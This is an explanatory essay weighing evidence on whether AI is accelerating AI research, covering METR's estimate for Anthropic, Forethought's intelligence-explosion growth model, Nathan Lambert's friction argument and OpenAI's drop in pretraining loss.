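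The data got better because developers collected more of the web and filtered it more carefully. Models now do some of the filtering. In one project that Yang and colleagues describe, Llama 3 rated web pages for educational value, and a classifier learned to predict its ratings. Training on the pages that the classifier selected, most of which people had written for other people, raised scores on two standard tests by 12% and 24%.

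These results may not carry over to the largest models. Patel and Han suspect that big models need less careful filtering because they have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also didn't test synthetic data. Their experiment is good evidence that training data matters, but it doesn't measure the value of corrections because it didn't separate corrected text from other writing.

The leading developers don't appear to publish a breakdown of how much of their training feedback comes from people, programs and other models. Spending figures wouldn't settle the question either, because an expert may be paid the same for a day spent writing a test as for a day spent grading answers, but contribute much more to progress by writing the test.

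### How much of the research does AI do?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and its AI agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. Shipping eight times as much code doesn't make research eight times as fast. If writing code used to take 57% of the time and became eight times as fast while everything else stayed the same, the whole job would go about twice as fast. The engineers may also just be writing longer code to do the same things.

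*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic, with the company's permission, and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

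Outsiders can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A good alternative explanation is that Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In a response to METR's report in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. If coding agents had caused the second speed-up, you might expect the industry's best models to be improving four times as fast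 as before 2024, but they are not improving that quickly.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But both explanations can be partly right, since agents could have helped Anthropic build its reinforcement learning.

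Human corrections aren't the main cause in either account, but they could be part of both, because a researcher who rejects an agent's bad experiment or fixes its code is also correcting AI. Neither account measures how much slower the research would have been without those corrections.

### Would automated research speed itself up?

If AI did all the research, human corrections would no longer be part of the loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether progress would then accelerate even if computing power stayed fixed. In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made AI efficient enough for the same computers to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they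 need a month and a half, so progress speeds up.

To find out which case is more realistic, Forethought compares how fast software has improved with how fast cumulative research effort has grown. This gives r, the growth condition introduced earlier, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. For example, image recognition software doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If cumulative research effort doubled every 12.6 months, r would be 12.6/9 = 1.4.

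Epoch AI's more careful analysis also gave a central estimate of 1.4 for r in image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought considers image recognition more relevant to advanced AI than those four areas, and mentions a preliminary analysis suggesting that r is at least as high for language models.

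With fixed computing power, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 days, the range for image recognition gives very different results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (low end) | 19% longer | 60 days |
| 1 (threshold) | The same | 30 days |
| 1.4 (central estimate) | 18% shorter | 14 days |
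| 2.4 (high end) | 33% shorter | 6 days |

The main uncertainty is whether r would stay the same once AI did the research and computing power stopped growing. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers. But those researchers also had more computing power each year, so some of the progress credited to their work probably came from larger experiments. If so, r would be lower when only the number of researchers grows.

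Forethought acknowledges that limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model could slow progress. It replies that better software also reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. This argument holds for methods that researchers can test on small models, but not for those that only show an advantage at very large scale. Forethought's Tom Davidson takes seriously the possibility that such methods exist.

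In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks accelerating progress is more likely, because AI seems to have added more research labour at Anthropic than he expected. Progress there roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps. But the result is also compatible with computing power capping progress at several times today's pace, and Davidson thinks it "could still go either way".

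### The case for friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will do more and more of the work of building models. But he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because each step of the loop loses some of the gain.

One loss comes from research that is hard to score. An agent can improve a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, without making the model more useful. The best researchers make many improvements work together, and Lambert thinks most of the difficulty in the final stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He remembers similar hype during his PhD about AutoML, which used automated search to design models, and says AutoML never changed his job.

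Supervision causes another loss. Suppose a researcher needs ten minutes to brief an agent and check its work. In an eight-hour day she can handle 48 tasks, whether she has 50 agents or 5,000. The agents also tend to produce similar ideas, because they are copies of similar models. And people still decide who gets expensive computing time, so Lambert doubts that any company would let AI models run experiments unsupervised with billions of dollars' worth of it.

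The best reply to his first point is that narrow research has mattered a lot. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data helped more than better model design, and they cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many ways of choosing data. The reply on supervision is that agents can brief and check other agents. This helps if the checking agent catches most of the mistakes, but copies of the same model may miss the same mistakes.

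METR's estimate is also some evidence against Lambert, since the pace of progress roughly doubled despite all these sources of friction. It doesn't refute him, because progress can still be linear at twice the earlier rate, and he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. The two forecasts will differ much more clearly if the pace doubles again.

If Lambert is right, people will remain important to AI progress for a long time, but partly as a bottleneck.

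### The jump in pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published the strongest evidence so far of a recent acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text they haven't seen, measured by log-perplexity. This is the logarithm of the perplexity described earlier, also called pretraining loss, and lower values mean better predictions.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

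Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to estimate how fast pretraining loss was falling. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

AI's contribution to research is one possible cause of the sudden drop in loss, but there are several others. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using computing power it hadn't been able to use before. gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. This would explain the drop without any feedback loop, and the loss should then fall more slowly once the backlog of research runs out.

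Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. The mix of training data could also matter, because OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase. A model trained on more code would probably score better even if it hadn't improved at anything else.

Some of the bend in the curve may come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If GPT-4o needed 10% fewer tokens than GPT-4 for the same code and predicted the code as a whole equally well, its loss per token would be 0.91/0.9 = 1.01, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. This would partly hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the later drop look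 more sudden than it was. Mowshowitz doubts that such artifacts explain the whole pattern.

Human corrections could also have contributed, through the repaired code that programmers publish. But pretraining loss is a poor measure of their effect, because companies mostly use human feedback after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later.

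Training after pretraining can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast over time as the best open models did overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%).

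Pachocki thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Even if that happens, developers won't be able to tell from a falling loss alone what caused it. To measure how much corrections contribute, a developer could train two models with the same design and computing power, one on code that people had corrected and the other on the AI's original versions of the same code. The developer could then train a third model on versions that another AI had corrected, to measure how much of the benefit still required people.
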